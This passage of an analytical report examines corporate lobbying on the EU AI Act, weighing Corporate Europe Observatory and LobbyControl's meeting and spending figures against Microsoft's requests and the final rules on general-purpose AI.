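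| With Breton in person | None listed | 24 May 2023 | None identified |
| With Vestager in person | 28 April 2023, 4 June 2024 | 24 May 2023 | None identified |
| With their advisers only | 28 May 2021, 2 March 2023 | 26 June 2023 | 11 October 2021, 7 June 2023 |
| With members of Parliament, up to January 2023 | 14 | 28 | 10 |

The last row comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which counted all three companies' meetings the same way, by searching the subject fields of Parliament's meeting records for AI and similar terms. Only members leading work on a law had to report their meetings, so the true numbers are higher. Google again had twice as many meetings as Microsoft. Meta had the fewest of the three, although it declared the largest lobbying budget.

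Google, which had more meetings than Microsoft, sent the Commission a paper in July 2022 arguing that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that their makers would find some of the Act's requirements difficult or impossible to meet. Microsoft's position in the March 2023 minutes was much the same.

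## What Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that large budgets gave technology companies privileged access to officials, that the companies used this access to shape the AI Act, and that the law became weaker as a result. The evidence for unequal access is strong, but the evidence that Microsoft influenced the text is much weaker, because its requests had mixed success and several governments wanted similar changes.

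### The groups and their funding

Corporate Europe Observatory is a research and campaign group in Brussels. It wants the EU to keep technology lobbyists away from lawmaking, as the EU is supposed to do with tobacco companies. According to *Who we are*, the group receives about €1 million a year in foundation grants and does not accept money from companies or EU institutions. Its funders in 2024 included the Open Society Initiative for Europe (€129,570) and Reset (€70,167), whose stated goal is to stop large technology companies "from profiting off public harm".

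LobbyControl is a German association with a similar purpose. Its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025/2026*, puts 2025 income at €2.24 million, about 84% of it from individual donors and members. LobbyControl takes no donations from companies, and no donor may provide more than 10% of its budget.

### The industry totals

For the 2021 study, Bank and colleagues began with 1,277 registered organisations that had declared an interest in the digital economy. They kept those that provide digital technology or services, then added members of trade associations and companies from a Forbes list. The resulting 612 organisations had combined lobbying costs of €97 million, more than any other industry. The total excludes 69 companies that mainly work in other industries, 84 that had no register entry and 18 that gave no costs.

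The groups repeated the exercise twice:

| Study | Industry total | Ten largest spenders |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | €97 million | More than €32 million |
| September 2023 | €113 million | €40 million |
| October 2025 | €151 million | €49 million |

Counting both trade associations and the companies that fund them inflates these totals, and using the bottom of each declared range lowers them, but nobody has measured either effect.

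Microsoft accounts for little of the growth. Its declared spending fell slightly between the first two studies, while Corporate Europe Observatory attributed €6 million of the €16 million rise in total spending to Meta and Apple. The total then rose by another €38 million, of which Microsoft contributed €2 million, according to figures Kroet reported. The ten largest spenders account for only €9 million of that second rise, so most of it came from smaller spenders or organisations new to the list.

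In its November 2023 report *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory said the growth to €113 million was linked to Parliament's plan to regulate general-purpose AI. The dates do not fit this explanation well. Parliament's lead negotiators made their proposal in March 2023, but the spending in the September 2023 total was probably mostly from 2022 or earlier. Microsoft's figure probably covered the year to June 2022, which ended five months before ChatGPT was released. The increase may reflect the Council's earlier debate on general-purpose AI, or other laws.

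### Who met officials about AI

The groups' meeting counts are more relevant to the AI Act than the spending totals because they concern AI specifically. Corporate Europe Observatory based its February 2023 count of Parliament's AI meetings on records from Parltrack, a project that gathers data on the European Parliament. It also included meetings that mentioned Parliament's special committee on AI, and grouped outside participants by type, such as industry, trade associations and civil society.

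The search found 1,012 meetings with 551 lobbyists up to mid-January 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of them. Some members who were required to report their meetings did so only after the group contacted them, and members' assistants were not required to report theirs. A similar search, reported in *Byte by byte*, found 277 meetings in 2023 up to 12 October, and the industry share had risen to two-thirds.

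Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside organisations in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Microsoft's five meetings with Commissioners and their cabinets would make up about 6% of the industry meetings if Corporate Europe Observatory counted them the same way.

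*Byte by byte* explains how it coded Parliament's meetings but gives no rule for the Commission's. It does not say whether a group event counted once or once per participant, or whether duplicates in the LobbyFacts data were removed. These details could change the exact numbers, but they are unlikely to change the finding that industry had far more meetings than civil society. Civil society's share would reach a quarter only if 49 of the 84 industry meetings were counted in error.

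The imbalance was also larger than usual. Companies and their associations had about 75% of the meetings that Bank and colleagues counted on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, compared with 87% of the meetings on AI. Across all subjects, non-governmental organisations had 22% of meetings with cabinets under the 2019–2024 Commission, according to Table.Media figures that LobbyControl cites. They had about 12% of the AI meetings.

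### Does money buy access?

A large budget pays for a permanent presence in Brussels, which small organisations can rarely afford. A parliamentary assistant told Corporate Europe Observatory that Microsoft had an office 100 metres from Parliament and met members regularly, so that "you have already established a connection" when a law like the AI Act comes up.

But an individual organisation's budget is a poor predictor of its access, as Meta's few AI meetings show. In Parliament, the consumer organisation BEUC had 18 recorded meetings on AI up to January 2023, four more than Microsoft, and the digital rights network EDRi had 11, one more than Meta.

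Part of the pattern also has an innocent explanation. Officials who write rules for AI models need to know how the models work, and in 2023 only a few companies could tell them from experience. Those companies also had the most to lose from the rules, so they had reason to spend money and ask for meetings. This explains why Google and Microsoft met officials often, but not why the Commission's senior officials had only one recorded AI meeting with academics, who could have provided much of the same expertise without the same commercial interest.

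### What Microsoft asked for, and what it got

Microsoft's position changed during the negotiations. In autumn 2022 it wrote to the Czech presidency of the Council that it saw "no need" for a specific section on general-purpose AI. In March 2023 members of its ethics team argued for voluntary commitments, according to Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of Parliament who met them. By September, after Parliament had voted for binding duties, Microsoft was welcoming Parliament's "more targeted approach" and asking for changes to the details. The final law includes a chapter on general-purpose AI, despite Microsoft's original objection.

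Its later requests appear in papers it sent to member states during the trilogue, including one of 11 September 2023 and an "updated position" of 13 October. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the papers from the Swedish government and quoted short passages. The table compares the main requests with the adopted AI Act.

| Microsoft's request | Adopted rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove references to independent experts | Makers of the most capable models must test them, but need not use outside experts | Mostly succeeded |
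| Exempt models not placed on the market | Models used only for research, development or prototyping before release fall outside the definition | Mostly succeeded |
| Refer to "energy efficiency", not "environmental impact" | Makers must document energy consumption, but not wider environmental effects | Mostly succeeded |
| Cover only the most capable models | All makers have basic duties, with some exemptions for open-source models; the heaviest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk" | Partly succeeded |
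| Limit transparency rules to image, audio and video | Chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and the duty to mark generated content includes text | Failed |
| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Makers must publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy | Failed |

Even where Microsoft got what it wanted, it may not have caused the result. The United States government had also asked for looser wording on independent experts in August 2023, and Google and Meta had also objected to environmental reporting. An exemption for unreleased models fits a law that mainly regulates products on the market, so negotiators might have included one anyway. On outside experts, Microsoft got only part of what it wanted. The Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, and the voluntary code of practice of July 2025, which Microsoft signed,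 calls for external evaluators in many cases.

The copyright outcome is hard to explain by lobbying power alone. Microsoft, Google and Meta, which had three of the largest lobbying budgets in Brussels, all opposed the disclosure rule but failed to stop it. Microsoft called the rule "disproportionate and burdensome".

More direct evidence of influence would be successive drafts showing that a government adopted Microsoft's wording after receiving its paper, or an official's note giving the company's argument as the reason for a change. *Byte by byte* does not provide such evidence for any clause. The 97 meetings were with the Commission, whereas the trilogue papers reached national governments through a channel that the Commission's meeting lists do not cover, so the meetings cannot explain what happened to the papers.

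In January 2026, the two groups compared lobbying demands article by article with the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's proposal to loosen several digital laws (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU*, 2026). This method examines what changed in a law, which a count of meetings cannot do. But a match between a demand and a proposal does not show whether officials took the idea from the company, a government or their own analysis.

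### Did Microsoft have inside knowledge?

In October 2023 negotiators were considering a tiered plan, with some rules for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that the press first reported the plan on 17 October, four days after the date on Microsoft's updated paper. It concludes that Microsoft had "insider knowledge" of the closed talks.

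The passage *Byte by byte* quotes is weak evidence for this, because a company could have made the same argument without seeing any confidential plan. Microsoft asked for rules "focusing only on the most capable category of models". Google had already told member states in early September that the law should "focus only on the most capable foundation models", a sentence *Byte by byte* also quotes. Parliament's June position, which set extra duties for some kinds of model, had already made tiered rules an obvious subject for discussion.

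Some information about the talks was also circulating. After the trilogue of 2–3 October, one of Parliament's lead negotiators reported that the parties had "started to converge on a common vision on foundation models", according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Bitkom (2023), a position paper from the German digital industry association, discussed an informal paper by five governments and a separate German statement. Its file name is dated 13 October, the same date as on Microsoft's paper. The position paper does not mention the tiered plan, but the association clearly knew about positions inside the Council.

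Google's language is more revealing than Microsoft's. In an October paper on the tiered approach, Google (2023) discussed "very capable foundation models" and "general purpose AI systems at scale". These terms closely match the negotiators' categories, although Google may have written the paper after the press reports.

Microsoft may well have known about the plan. The word "updated" suggests that something had prompted a new paper, and an anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the company's lobbyists "detect everything". If Microsoft did know, it was probably one of several organisations with good sources in the Council. That would still be a real advantage over groups without them, but the quoted sentence does not prove that Microsoft knew.

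### France, Germany and Italy

According to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023), negotiators seemed close to agreement on the tiered plan on 24 October, but talks broke down on 10 November after larger member states tried to withdraw it. France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements, according to an overview by Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models.

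On the day of the last planned trilogue, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* attributed this "dramatic turnaround" to intense lobbying by large technology companies. But opposition was already broad in October, when Germany and the five governments in Bitkom's account (France, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia and Ireland) wanted to remove foundation models from the Act.

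France also had its own reasons, as it hoped that Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in May 2023, would become a European rival to OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, argued that the proposed rules would effectively ban European language models. Germany had a similar interest in Aleph Alpha, which had recently raised $500 million. About 150 European companies had signed an open letter against the rules.

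Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* notes that the stricter tier would mainly have affected leading providers from outside Europe, which fits this national explanation badly. If France had cared only about Mistral's costs in 2023, it might have welcomed that tier. France may have expected Mistral to reach it, or may have objected on principle to regulating models. Arguments from American companies may also have influenced its position.

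Microsoft's October paper, however, accepted rules for the most capable models, while the three governments resisted any binding rules for models. Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral in February 2024, including a €15 million investment, but that came after the political deal and does not show that the two companies had worked together during the negotiations. The three governments also lost their main demand, since the Act contains binding duties.

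### Was the law weakened?

The final Act is much stricter on general-purpose AI than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which put no specific duties on its makers. Compared with Parliament's position of June 2023, the result is mixed. Parliament wanted every maker of a foundation model to assess risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. The final Act drops these duties for ordinary models. For models with systemic risk, it adds adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and a duty to report serious incidents.

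*Byte by byte* came out before the December deal, when the three governments' resistance made a much weaker result look likely. Its conclusion that companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing requirements for foundation models was therefore premature.

The group has a better case on high-risk AI. The Commission's proposal automatically classed systems in listed areas, such as employment, as high-risk. The final Act exempts a system in these areas from most of the duties if the company decides it poses no significant risk. Parliament's legal service had warned that the compromise left companies "wide room" to decide for themselves, and more than a hundred civil society organisations had objected. Microsoft supported an opt-out but wanted companies to keep their assessments internally and show them to authorities on request. It got part of this, because companies have to provide the assessment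 only when authorities ask, but they must register the system in an EU database.

Microsoft has said little publicly about the groups' findings. In February 2023 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "unable to accommodate" a request for comment, and Google and Meta did not reply. The Commission did not answer a question about experts with industry funding. Euronews asked Microsoft for comment for Kroet's article on the 2025 spending study, but the article contains no reply.

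Bitkom defends the industry's position most fully. It imagines one model used both to detect skin cancer and to screen job applicants. Skin colour matters for detecting cancer but must not affect hiring, so the model's maker cannot assess the risk properly without knowing the use. This is a good argument against requiring a full risk assessment for every model. It is much weaker against duties to document a model, secure it or summarise its training data, because a maker can do this without knowing what its customers will build.
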